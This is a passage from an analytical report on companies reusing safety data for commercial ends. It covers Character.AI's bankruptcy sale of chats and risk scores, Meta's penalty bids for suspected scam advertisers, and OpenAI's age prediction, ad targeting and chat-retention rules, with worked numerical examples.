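Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid, worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that about $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of Character.ai's technology, but the license excludes the app and users' chat histories.

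In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejected the idea that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair reason to transfer the chats, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, but it doesn't explain why the November agreement left the new owner free to use them for other purposes. The company's statement that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards does not specify any limits.

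The company also promised not to transfer under-18 users' accounts, or data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. It had planned to include them but excluded them after the states objected, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). By the states' figures, the sale would still include roughly 19 million US accounts.

The records could include chats that users wrote as minors, which the states had asked the court to protect. Someone who used the app at 16 and has since turned 18 no longer has an under-18 account, and other users may have given a false age, especially after Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in 2025. The announcement does not explain how the company will handle either group.

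The sale also includes the AI models, which Character.AI has disclosed it trains on users' interactions. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that removing minors' chats from the sale would not remove what the models had learned from them. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data.

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not ruled on the sale. In the latest reported ruling, on November 24, Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the approval was conditional on Character.AI naming the firm's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors. A privacy ombudsman, appointed on November 18, is to advise the court, and the sale hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

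### Were safety labels for sale?

Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged. The attorneys general said these scores would go to the buyer along with the chats, profiles and IP addresses. If they are right, the November proposal included the sale of safety labels attached to identifiable people.

It is unclear whether the scores are still included. The company's auction announcement refers to "user information" without mentioning the scores. Neither the announcement nor the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the objection mentions moderation records, such as users' reports and reviewers' decisions. According to the summary, though, Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given to the court, the states or users.

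Leaving the scores out of a sale would not necessarily be safer, because a new owner running the same app would not know which users had already shown signs of being at risk. With the scores, the owner could protect those users from the first day, but it could also find the people most dependent on the product. A useful condition would therefore let the buyer use the scores only for safety.

### Advertising, product development and a change of owner

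Avast's browsing records were reused mainly for advertising and marketing. Jumpshot sold the records themselves, and each sale created another copy outside Avast's control. Crisis Text Line's conversations were used for product development, and Loris sold software trained on them. Both uses are documented, and both were far removed from the antivirus protection and crisis support people had wanted.

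Character.AI's case is a change of owner and may never become repurposing. If Smirks and Pangs only runs the app, it will use the chats for the same purpose as before. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer was also due to receive the company's ad network accounts, but this does not show that the buyer plans to target ads with chats or risk scores. For now, that use is only feared, although the November terms would have permitted it.

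Better anonymization would have helped Avast's users most, because the main danger to them was that a buyer would identify them. It would not have addressed King's objection to making money from a crisis line. It is hardly an option for Character.AI, since users can keep their chat histories only if the new owner knows which account each chat belongs to. Those users' protection depends on the conditions of the sale, which the court can still set before any data is transferred.

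## How safety scores enter pricing, ranking and enforcement thresholds

A company can make money from a safety score without sharing any data. Meta scores advertisers for likely fraud before they bid for ad space on Facebook and Instagram. Since 2024, it has charged likely scammers more when it isn't certain enough to ban them.

Critics of such systems often treat two different complaints as one. The first is that a company reuses a safety score to make money, for example by using a fraud score to set prices. The second is that it weakens a safety tool to protect income, for example by banning fewer fraudsters because each ban loses a customer. Weakening a tool isn't strictly repurposing, since the score still serves its original aim, only less often, but it can hurt users just as much.

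### One score, several actions

Imagine a classifier that gives each advertiser a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. If its scores are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 advertisers who score 0.7 really are fraudsters. The other 30 are honest businesses that look suspicious, perhaps because they are new or promise large discounts. A platform might act on the scores like this:

| Fraud score | Action | Main drawback |
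| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more | Ban the advertiser | A few honest businesses lose their accounts |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | Charge more for ads | Fraudsters who can afford it stay |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Demote the ads, so fewer people see them | Honest businesses lose sales without knowing why |
| Below 0.30 | Ignore the score | Some fraud gets through |

Whoever at the company chooses these cut-offs has to judge which mistakes are worse. Suppose the platform could only ban advertisers or leave them alone. Of 100 advertisers who score exactly 0.95, about 95 are fraudsters and five are honest. Starting bans at that score makes sense if one wrongful ban does as much harm as letting 19 fraudsters carry on, because 95 / 5 = 19. A platform that considered a wrongful ban only twice as bad as letting one fraudster carry on would start bans at 0.67.

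These harms also fall on different people, because the platform loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans a business, but its users lose money when it lets a fraudster stay.

### Where the score enters an ad auction

Advertisers compete for space on Meta's platforms in automatic auctions, and the highest bid doesn't always win. Instagram says on a help page that its system combines the bid, the "estimated action rate" and an ad quality score, and shows the ad with the highest total. The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the person is to respond.

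In a simplified ad auction, an ad's total value is its bid times the predicted number of responses, plus its quality. Suppose a shoe shop and a scammer promoting a fake investment scheme compete for the same thousand showings, and the platform expects one response to either ad. The shop bids $20 per response and its ad's quality is worth $2, for a total of $22. The scammer bids $30 and the ad's quality is worth −$2, for a total of $28, so the scammer wins. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, the scammer pays $24 per response.

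Now the platform subtracts $10 from the scheme's total because of its fraud score, which lowers the total to $18. The shop wins and pays $16. The penalty keeps a scam away from a thousand people and costs the platform $8.

But a scammer who earns more from each victim might bid $40. The total after the penalty is still $28, so the scammer wins and pays $34. The same thousand people see the scam, and the platform earns $10 more than it did without the penalty.

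Personalization can undo the penalty for the people who most need its protection. If the platform expects two responses instead of one from people who have clicked on investment scams before, the scheme's $30 bid counts as $60. Even after the penalty, its total is $48, above the shop's $22. The platform could avoid this by not treating earlier clicks on suspected scams as a sign of interest.

### What Reuters reported about Meta

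In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz used internal documents to describe Meta's system. The documents dated from 2021 to 2025 and came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to the Gulf Times reprint, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. Horwitz's article is part of the prize-winning series collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

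Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an auction, an arrangement Meta called "penalty bids". Reuters did not give the size of the surcharge. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the leaked documents "a selective view" and answered some of the specific charges:

| What Reuters reported | Meta's reply |
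| --- | --- |
| Users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, worth about $7 billion a year to Meta | User reports of scam ads fell 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 |
| Meta projected that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure was lower |
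| Meta charged likely scammers more when it was less than 95% certain | The aim was to make them less competitive, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue |
| The team vetting suspect advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| People who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them | No specific reply reported |

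Stone's reply confirms that penalty bids exist, so this use of a safety score is documented. The scale of the fraud is less certain. The 10.1% figure covers illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams, and Meta later concluded that it also included many legitimate ads. The $7 billion from higher-risk scam ads alone would be about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta told the technology newsletter Platformer that fraud brought in less than 10% of revenue, but Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* noted that the company gave no other figure.

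The 134 million removals can't be compared directly with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because the first figure is the number of pieces of content Meta took down and the second is the number of times scam ads were shown. A single ad can be shown millions of times.

The 58% fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, as long as people still bother to report scams. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but people who get no response when they report messages may well stop reporting ads too.

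### Deterrence or income

Meta presents penalty bids as a deterrent. Santa Clara County, California, calls them a way of "facilitating, promoting, and profiting from" scams in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026).

Suppose 800 suspected advertisers each spend $1,000 a month. Their average fraud probability is 0.7, so about 560 are fraudulent and 240 are honest. The platform adds a 20% surcharge, and everyone who stays buys the same ads for $1,200. Monthly revenue falls below the original $800,000 only if more than about 133 advertisers, or one in six, leave.

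| Advertisers who leave | Monthly revenue | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $960,000 | +$160,000 |
| 100 | $840,000 | +$40,000 |
| 133 | $800,400 | +$400 |
| 200 | $720,000 | −$80,000 |
| 400 | $480,000 | −$320,000 |

If no advertisers leave, the surcharge only raises revenue. All 560 fraudsters reach as many people as before, and the platform collects an extra $112,000 from them, plus $48,000 from honest businesses it wrongly suspects. If 400 advertisers leave and most of them are fraudsters, the surcharge deters fraud at the platform's expense.

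Revenue alone doesn't show which advertisers left. Suppose 200 leave. If all 200 are fraudsters, 360 fraudsters remain. If 150 of the 200 are honest, 510 fraudsters remain. Revenue is $720,000 in both cases. The second outcome is quite plausible, because a fraudster who takes payments and ships nothing can absorb a 20% surcharge more easily than a shop with ordinary costs.

The table also assumes that nobody buys the ad space given up by advertisers who leave, but in an auction somebody usually does. If other advertisers pay 80 cents for every dollar the leavers used to spend, the platform breaks even when one in two suspects leaves, rather than one in six, since 400 × $1,200 + 400 × $800 = $800,000. Profit therefore doesn't show whether the surcharge deters fraud, because a surcharge could deter fraud and still be profitable, or be unprofitable and mostly drive away honest businesses.

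Meta's test results fit deterrence better than pure monetization. Scam reports fell and the company apparently gave up a little revenue, but Stone did not say how large either change was. The test compared penalty bids with charging everyone normal prices. Penalty bids preserve income that Meta would lose by banning the suspects. Reuters described the financial effect as mixed, because higher prices on the remaining scam ads offset some of the lost sales.

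Santa Clara County responds that Meta "need only reject those scam ads". In the example, rejecting all 800 advertisers would stop 560 fraudsters but also shut out 240 honest businesses, which is a serious harm. Verifying the suspects' identities might be better. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 each, according to the internal documents. At $20, checking all 800 would cost $16,000, or 2% of what they spend in a month. Some fraudsters would get through with fake papers, but in Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that Meta had turned the vendor down because its process took too long.

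Uncertainty is also a poor excuse for how Meta treated Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of Beijing Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when.

### Revenue guardrails

A revenue guardrail limits how much income a safety team's actions may cost the company. In the first half of 2025, Meta set this limit at 0.15% of its revenue for the team that vetted questionable advertisers, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it took in. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

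Meta estimated internally in late 2024 that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. The team would therefore have reached its limit after removing about 4% of this income, even if it blocked no legitimate ads.

A cap on lost revenue is useful because a faulty classifier could block thousands of honest businesses overnight, and the cap would force someone to check before the damage spread. A cap meant to catch such mistakes would count only revenue from legitimate ads, but Meta's also counted revenue from scams, so the team used up its allowance even when it made no mistakes.

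Meta's other targets give some support to Stone's claim that the limit was not a hard one. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Santa Clara County objects that Meta could hit such a target just by increasing its total revenue, which is partly right. Revenue grew from $164.5 billion to about $201 billion, so if the income from banned ads had stayed the same, its share would have fallen to about 8.3%, which is roughly two thirds of the planned cut.

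The rest would still have required Meta to give up about $1.9 billion a year, more than six times what a 0.15% guardrail would allow annually. Either the limit was not strict, as Stone said, or staff expected other advertisers to replace most of the lost income.

Other documents link enforcement to revenue more directly. In May 2025, staff examined a group of Chinese ad accounts that had spent $28 million in a month on ads that broke Meta's rules. More than three quarters of the money came through agency partners whose ads Meta did not take down automatically when its systems flagged them. An employee who was asked whether Meta would punish those partners said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the spending, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth did not object. Stone said these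 figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta also allowed larger advertisers more strikes before banning them. It would not ban a small advertiser until it had flagged the account at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Meta already had these warnings and chose how many to tolerate, so no classifier could fix the problem.

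In 2024 a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue in half a year. Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

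Strict enforcement in one country can also move fraud elsewhere. After Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. This recovered much of the lost revenue, but staff noted that it also moved the harm to those countries. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of total revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed that the company had tried to stall regulation, and said that 70% of its revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

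### The lawsuits of 2026

Several plaintiffs have sued Meta based on these reports. The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, in April, and Santa Clara County followed in May. On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, accusing Meta of deceiving consumers about its efforts against scams (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state's complaint also alleges that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them. Rhode Island wants Meta to hand over its profits from the ads and wants the court to appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

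Both government suits rely heavily on Reuters, so they add legal pressure but little independent evidence. Santa Clara County makes a more serious allegation, that Meta can raise the 95% threshold "to smooth earnings or hit specific revenue targets". If Meta did that, it would be using its ban threshold to manage its finances. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but may not yet be able to prove it. It also alleges only that Meta has the ability, so this use remains a concern that has not been documented.

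Meta said it would fight the county's suit and that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in a year (Quartz, 2026). In another scam-ads case, Meta argued that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

The plaintiffs also have to overcome Section 230, the US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation argues that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Penalty bids could matter to the immunity question because Meta sets those prices itself.

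A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions against Meta over stock scams that had cost investors nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The judge found that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, so the ruling leaves open whether charging suspected fraudsters more is lawful.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" classifier

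Meta faced a similar choice in 2020, when it was still called Facebook, except that the safer option reduced engagement instead of ad sales. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". It found that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook then trained a classifier to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts in the news feed.

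In the first experiment, people saw less of this material, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often, which the company tracked as "sessions". In a second experiment, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, sessions no longer fell, and Facebook approved this version.

A made-up example shows how much the strength of a demotion matters. Suppose a post has a ranking score of 100, and a classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being bad for the world. If Facebook multiplies the ranking score by 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, the post drops to 28, below an ordinary post with a score of 60. If Facebook replaces the 0.9 with 0.3, the same classifier output lowers the post only to 76, and it stays above the ordinary post.

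This is a clear example of weakening a safety tool. Facebook used the predictions for their original purpose, not to find posts that would keep people scrolling, but only as far as it could without reducing sessions. It set that limit after the kind of A/B test that chatbot developers also use to tune their models. The decision is defensible because a feed can't protect people who stop opening it, and users' opinions of what is bad for the world don't measure actual harm. But fewer visits might also have been a sign that people were better off.

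The executives' comments in the article were about different changes, which Facebook had made around the 2020 election. Guy Rosen, who led its safety work, said the company had never planned to make those changes permanent.

### TikTok's moderation instructions

TikTok's case is closer to repurposing, although it involved human moderators instead of a classifier. *Invisible Censorship* (Biddle, Ribeiro and Dias, The Intercept, 2020) described internal instructions to keep certain videos out of "For You", TikTok's feed of recommended videos. The instructions covered videos of people with an "abnormal body shape", too many wrinkles or visible disabilities, and videos filmed in shabby homes. The stated reason was that such videos were less attractive and not worth recommending to new users.

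Here TikTok used moderators, whom people generally expect to remove harmful material, to hide videos of harmless people because it thought their appearance would put off new users. An outsider who saw only that a video had little reach could not have distinguished this from a safety decision.

A TikTok spokesman told The Intercept that the rules were an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. Limiting someone's reach to spare them abuse is a protective aim, even if it punishes the likely victim. But the reporters found no mention of bullying in the instructions, which were justified as a way to attract and keep new users. Their sources said the rules were in use until at least late 2019. The documents are strong evidence of what TikTok told its moderators to do, but not of how often they did it.

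## What chatbot providers record for safety and what else they may do with it

Meta's fraud scores describe advertisers, but chatbot providers compute similar labels about ordinary users, sometimes from things those users have told nobody else. OpenAI deserves the closest examination because it publishes fairly detailed rules and now sells ads in the same free conversations that it monitors for signs of danger.

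### One message through ChatGPT

Suppose Maya, a 19-year-old student in Ohio, opens ChatGPT on the free plan at 11:40 on a Sunday night. She writes that she has failed chemistry, can't stop crying and doesn't know how to tell her parents.

OpenAI receives Maya's message along with the time, her IP address and details of her phone. Software monitors the message for misuse, and a person may read the chat if the software finds a serious risk. OpenAI also has an estimate of whether Maya is an adult, which affects what ChatGPT will discuss with her. If she were a teenager whose account was linked to a parent's, signs of acute distress could trigger an alert to that parent. Because she is on the free plan, OpenAI also has to determine whether it may show an ad in her chat.

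| Step | What it can add to the record | How long OpenAI keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya sends the message | Text, time, IP address, device details | The chat stays until she deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Software checks for misuse | A flag on the message or account | No fixed period |
| A person reviews a flagged chat | A decision, such as a ban | No fixed period, and content behind a ban can outlast deletion |
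| Age prediction | An estimate of whether she is under 18 | No fixed period |
| Distress detection | An alert to a parent, for linked teen accounts | No fixed period |
| Ad selection | Ads she saw or clicked, topics of interest | Until she clears it, then up to 30 days |

The entries with no fixed period follow from a general rule. In its US privacy policy, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, except for data it needs for safety, security or legal reasons. It does not mention flags, scores or age estimates in its retention rules.

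Some providers limit how long they keep this data, but the limits are long. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), by the law professor Christakis, compares the terms, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. It reports that a chat can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes it if a human reviewer has read it, and that safety scores may be kept for seven years.

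Providers have good reasons to keep some of this data. If a provider erased its ban records after a month, the same scammer could come back every month. But a score is very hard to check after the chat has been deleted, because nobody can tell whether a high distress score came from a real crisis, a short story or a song lyric.

All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Christakis found that only Google's Gemini warns users about this in the chat interface, with a notice not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Maya would have to learn it from OpenAI's documents, which she is unlikely to open late on a bad night.

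### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI announced on January 20, 2026 that it was rolling out age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18 based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page about ads also lists the general topics a person discusses among the signals.

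The announcement doesn't give the weight of each signal. An account that is inactive during school hours and used for algebra questions in the evening might look like a teenager's, whatever birth date the user typed in, but a math teacher's account could look somewhat similar. Maya asks about chemistry late at night, so the model could easily classify her as 17.

OpenAI applies the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has too little information. This version reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Users can check in their settings whether OpenAI has added these safeguards. An adult given them by mistake can remove them by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-verification company.

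Most of these signals are ordinary usage data, which OpenAI would have even if it did not try to predict anyone's age. Age prediction therefore repurposes usage data for safety, which seems sensible. Asking everyone for an ID would be more accurate, but OpenAI or a vendor would then have to handle hundreds of millions of identity documents.

The January announcement did not mention advertising. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing ads twenty days later and now also uses the age estimate that governs safeguards to decide who is eligible for ads. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short comparison of the adult and teen versions, lists age prediction and the ban on ads for teenagers side by side.

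This probably wasn't function creep, because OpenAI had confirmed its plans for ads four days before it announced age prediction, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026). The ad rule also protects teenagers, but it means OpenAI gives up ad revenue each time it classes a free user as a minor.

Suppose 100,000 free accounts each have an estimated 30% to 50% chance of belonging to a minor, with an average of 40%. If the provider treats everyone above 30% as a teenager, it protects about 40,000 minors and wrongly restricts about 60,000 adults. If it raises the cut-off to 50%, those adults get their features back, the 40,000 minors lose their safeguards, and the provider can show ads to all 100,000 accounts. At $5 of ad revenue per account per year, the change would bring in $500,000 a year.

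OpenAI deserves credit for its policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt, because this works against its ad revenue. But the announcement gives no cut-off or error rates, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if OpenAI loosened the policy.

The exclusion also works only for people with accounts. The February test covered logged-in adults, but OpenAI now describes ads for logged-out users as appropriate for all audiences. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without an account could see them, because OpenAI has no account history to estimate their age from.

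OpenAI limits ads with mature content to eligible logged-in users. If eligibility depends on the age estimate, which seems likely, the estimate already helps determine who sees these ads, as well as who sees no ads at all. Similarly, if OpenAI took Maya for 17 and her selfie proved that she was 19, she would get the full version back and, on the free plan, presumably the ads too.

### Where ChatGPT shows ads

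Ads in ChatGPT spread from one country to 89 in a little over eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Expansion |
| --- | --- |
| February 9 | Test begins in the United States |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| June 6 | United Kingdom |
| July | Japan and South Korea |
| By August 11 | Mexico and Brazil |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces ads in 31 European countries from the following week |
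| October 21 | 26 more countries, for a total of 89 |

PPC Land reported that the US test reached $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists 31 countries, including Germany, France, Spain and Italy. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Only ChatGPT users on the Free plan or Go, a low-cost subscription, may see ads. Labeled ads appear below answers, and OpenAI is also testing ads while ChatGPT generates an image. The system ranks eligible ads by relevance and advertisers' bids. Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history, have no ads.

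OpenAI says that its ad system runs separately from the chat model, that ads don't influence answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. It also says it does not optimize for time spent. Free users can remove ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

### Whether personalization is on by default

Published accounts disagree about whether ChatGPT personalizes ads by default. Christakis found in February that it did in the United States, using past chats and stored memories if the memory feature was also on. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that OpenAI would ask people to opt in first.

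The disagreement is mostly due to regional differences. Pogorelec's description doesn't name a region, but it closely matches an email that OpenAI sent to European users on August 15. According to PPC Land, OpenAI told them in the email that ads would not be personalized at first and that it would ask each person before this changed.

OpenAI's documents support this explanation. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, the legal basis for personalized ads is the user's consent. According to its help page, personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

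For the United States, OpenAI's privacy policy states that it personalizes ads "subject to your settings", and the help page explains how to turn personalization off. Neither document explicitly states the default, but both describe a setting that users can turn off, and neither mentions asking them first. This fits what Christakis found. Personalization therefore appears to be opt-out in the United States and opt-in in Europe.

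This setting is easy to confuse with the one for marketing cookies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reported that OpenAI turned those cookies on by default for free users in April. OpenAI uses them for its own marketing on other platforms, not to choose ads in ChatGPT.

Under the European policy, even when personalization is off, generic ads can depend on the current chat, the user's location, the type of device and the time of day. The time of day is also a signal for age prediction, so if Maya wrote from Paris, her 11:40 p.m. message could help OpenAI both estimate her age and choose an ad for her.

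### Which data the ad system may use

The European policy is also useful because it lists the categories of data that OpenAI may use for each purpose. To prevent fraud and misuse, OpenAI may use almost every category it collects. The list for personalized ads is shorter:

| Category in the policy | Safety and security | Personalized ads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account details, including contact information and date of birth | Yes | Yes |
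| Prompts and uploads | Yes | Yes |
| Usage data | Yes | Yes |
| Device information | Yes | Yes |
| Log data, such as IP addresses | Yes | Not listed |
| Information people provide to prove their age or identity | Yes | Not listed |
| Information from outside partners | Yes | Not listed as a category, but the examples include data from advertisers |

A selfie taken to prove someone's age is therefore not on the ad list, which limits its reuse. But the policy has no category for flags, distress scores or age estimates. OpenAI computes these from other data, and prompts and usage data appear on both lists, so it is unclear from the lists whether a safety label may reach the ad system.

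OpenAI makes a broader promise in its US policy, stating that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That promise could rule out an ad profile based on someone's mental health, depending on what each state's law counts as sensitive. It would not obviously cover an age estimate based on bedtimes and homework questions.

### Keeping ads out of sensitive chats

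OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal or mental health and politics. According to its ad policies, last updated on November 20, the system applies such rules by considering the subject of a conversation, whether a sensitive matter is central to it, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention of a sensitive matter may not be enough to block ads, and a fictional or educational framing doesn't automatically make a chat eligible for them.

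Maya's message should qualify for protection because she is clearly upset and the chat is about that. If she had asked for a chemistry study plan and mentioned in passing that she was a little stressed, an ad for a tutoring app might be allowed.

The rule covers much more than crises. OpenAI names relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship as signs of vulnerability. To keep ads away from someone facing eviction, the provider has to identify the eviction, which a system designed only to prevent suicide would not need to do. A protective rule can therefore lead a company to classify more of its users' problems than it did before.

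Such labels would be valuable to some advertisers. Lenders, for example, would pay well to reach people who have just run out of money, and OpenAI allows ads for personal loans from approved US companies. OpenAI prevents the most obvious abuse by barring ads from conversations about serious financial hardship and banning all ads for debt settlement and credit repair.

The exclusion costs OpenAI money. PPC Land reported that advertisers were paying as little as $25 per thousand showings by mid-April, or 2.5 cents per ad. At that price, if the rule kept one ad out of each of ten million chats a day, OpenAI would lose $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. A slightly less sensitive classifier would recover some of that revenue.

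However, OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the rule, because few brands want to appear below a message about a dying parent. OpenAI states in its ad policies that some of the exclusions exist to protect advertisers. Those exclusions are more likely to last than a rule that only cost OpenAI money. But an advertiser that doesn't want to appear next to a message about grief may still be willing to advertise to the same person an hour later.

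OpenAI's rules are much less clear about that later ad. Suppose Maya turns on personalization, writes about her debts on Monday and asks for a cheap laptop on Wednesday. Monday's chat carries no ads, but on Wednesday the system can use past chats and memories to choose an ad. Neither the help page nor the ad policies specify whether a chat that was too sensitive to carry ads can still influence ads elsewhere. Senator Markey asked OpenAI essentially this question in his letter. In the terms used here, such reuse is permitted but not documented.

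Maya can prevent this by switching off the setting that lets past chats and memory influence ads. It would be better if OpenAI excluded sensitive chats from personalization for everyone and said so. To do that, it would have to keep a label on each sensitive chat so that the ad system could skip it. Companies can hardly avoid such labels, so the rules on how they use them matter a great deal.

OpenAI's published rules use age and sensitivity labels mainly to withhold ads. They contain nothing about using a distress label to find receptive customers or to keep people chatting. Such a use would be hard for outsiders to detect, because an ad chosen by a hidden distress score could look just like one chosen from the words of the chat. Christakis could not have detected it either, because he compared what providers publish and did not audit their systems. He describes his findings as "a landscape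 of structural opacity" rather than one of abuse.

### What happens to chats when users opt out

Christakis also examined how providers use chats to train their models. The table shows the position in February 2026, when only OpenAI had ads in its chatbot:

| Provider | Trains on chats by default? | What it may still use after an opt-out | Ads in the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | The whole chat, if the user rates any answer in it | Free and Go plans |
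| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Chats flagged by safety classifiers, for safety purposes | Presented as ad-free |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Chats on which the user gives feedback | Presented as ad-free |
| xAI (Grok) | Yes | The whole chat, if the user rates an answer in it | Presented as ad-free |

Anthropic's terms address safety labels most directly. If its classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use that conversation to improve its safety models, enforce its policies or advance safety research, even if the user has opted out of training. Users with flagged conversations, some of whom will have done nothing wrong, therefore have less control over their chats than other users do.

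The exception is still reasonable. If opting out also kept a chat away from safety work, anyone planning to misuse the model would opt out, and the company would lose its best examples of the behavior it most needs to detect. The stated uses are also close to the reason chats are flagged. Christakis credits Anthropic for being honest about the limits of its opt-out.

The rule on feedback is more likely to surprise people. If Maya has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-down on a cold answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, including the part about crying. Her click could help the company fix a bad answer, but she probably meant to rate only that reply.

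Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, partly for safety, even when the "Keep Activity" setting is off. It saves them for longer only when the setting is on, and that setting also allows Google to use them to improve its models. People who want to return to old conversations therefore have a strong reason to let Google train on their chats.

Anthropic can keep a user's data in its back-end systems for up to five years if the user allows training on it and for 30 days if not. If the user deletes a conversation, the longer period no longer applies to it.

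All these terms are hard to interpret because providers use the word "improve" for very different activities. Christakis points out that it can cover training a new model, adjusting an existing one, building safety classifiers and analyzing how people use the product. Someone might donate a chat to help build a self-harm detector but refuse to let a growth team study it, and a single "help improve" switch doesn't let them choose one without the other. He recommends separate controls for safety, analytics and training, as well as a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive topics, with no training or ads.

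X's terms are even broader. Since January 2026, they have licensed the company to use content, including prompts and outputs, "for any purpose". According to Christakis, this license appears to undercut the opt-out that X offers for Grok. It is an example of a use that a company's terms permit without any evidence that it occurs.

### Meta's use of AI chats for ads

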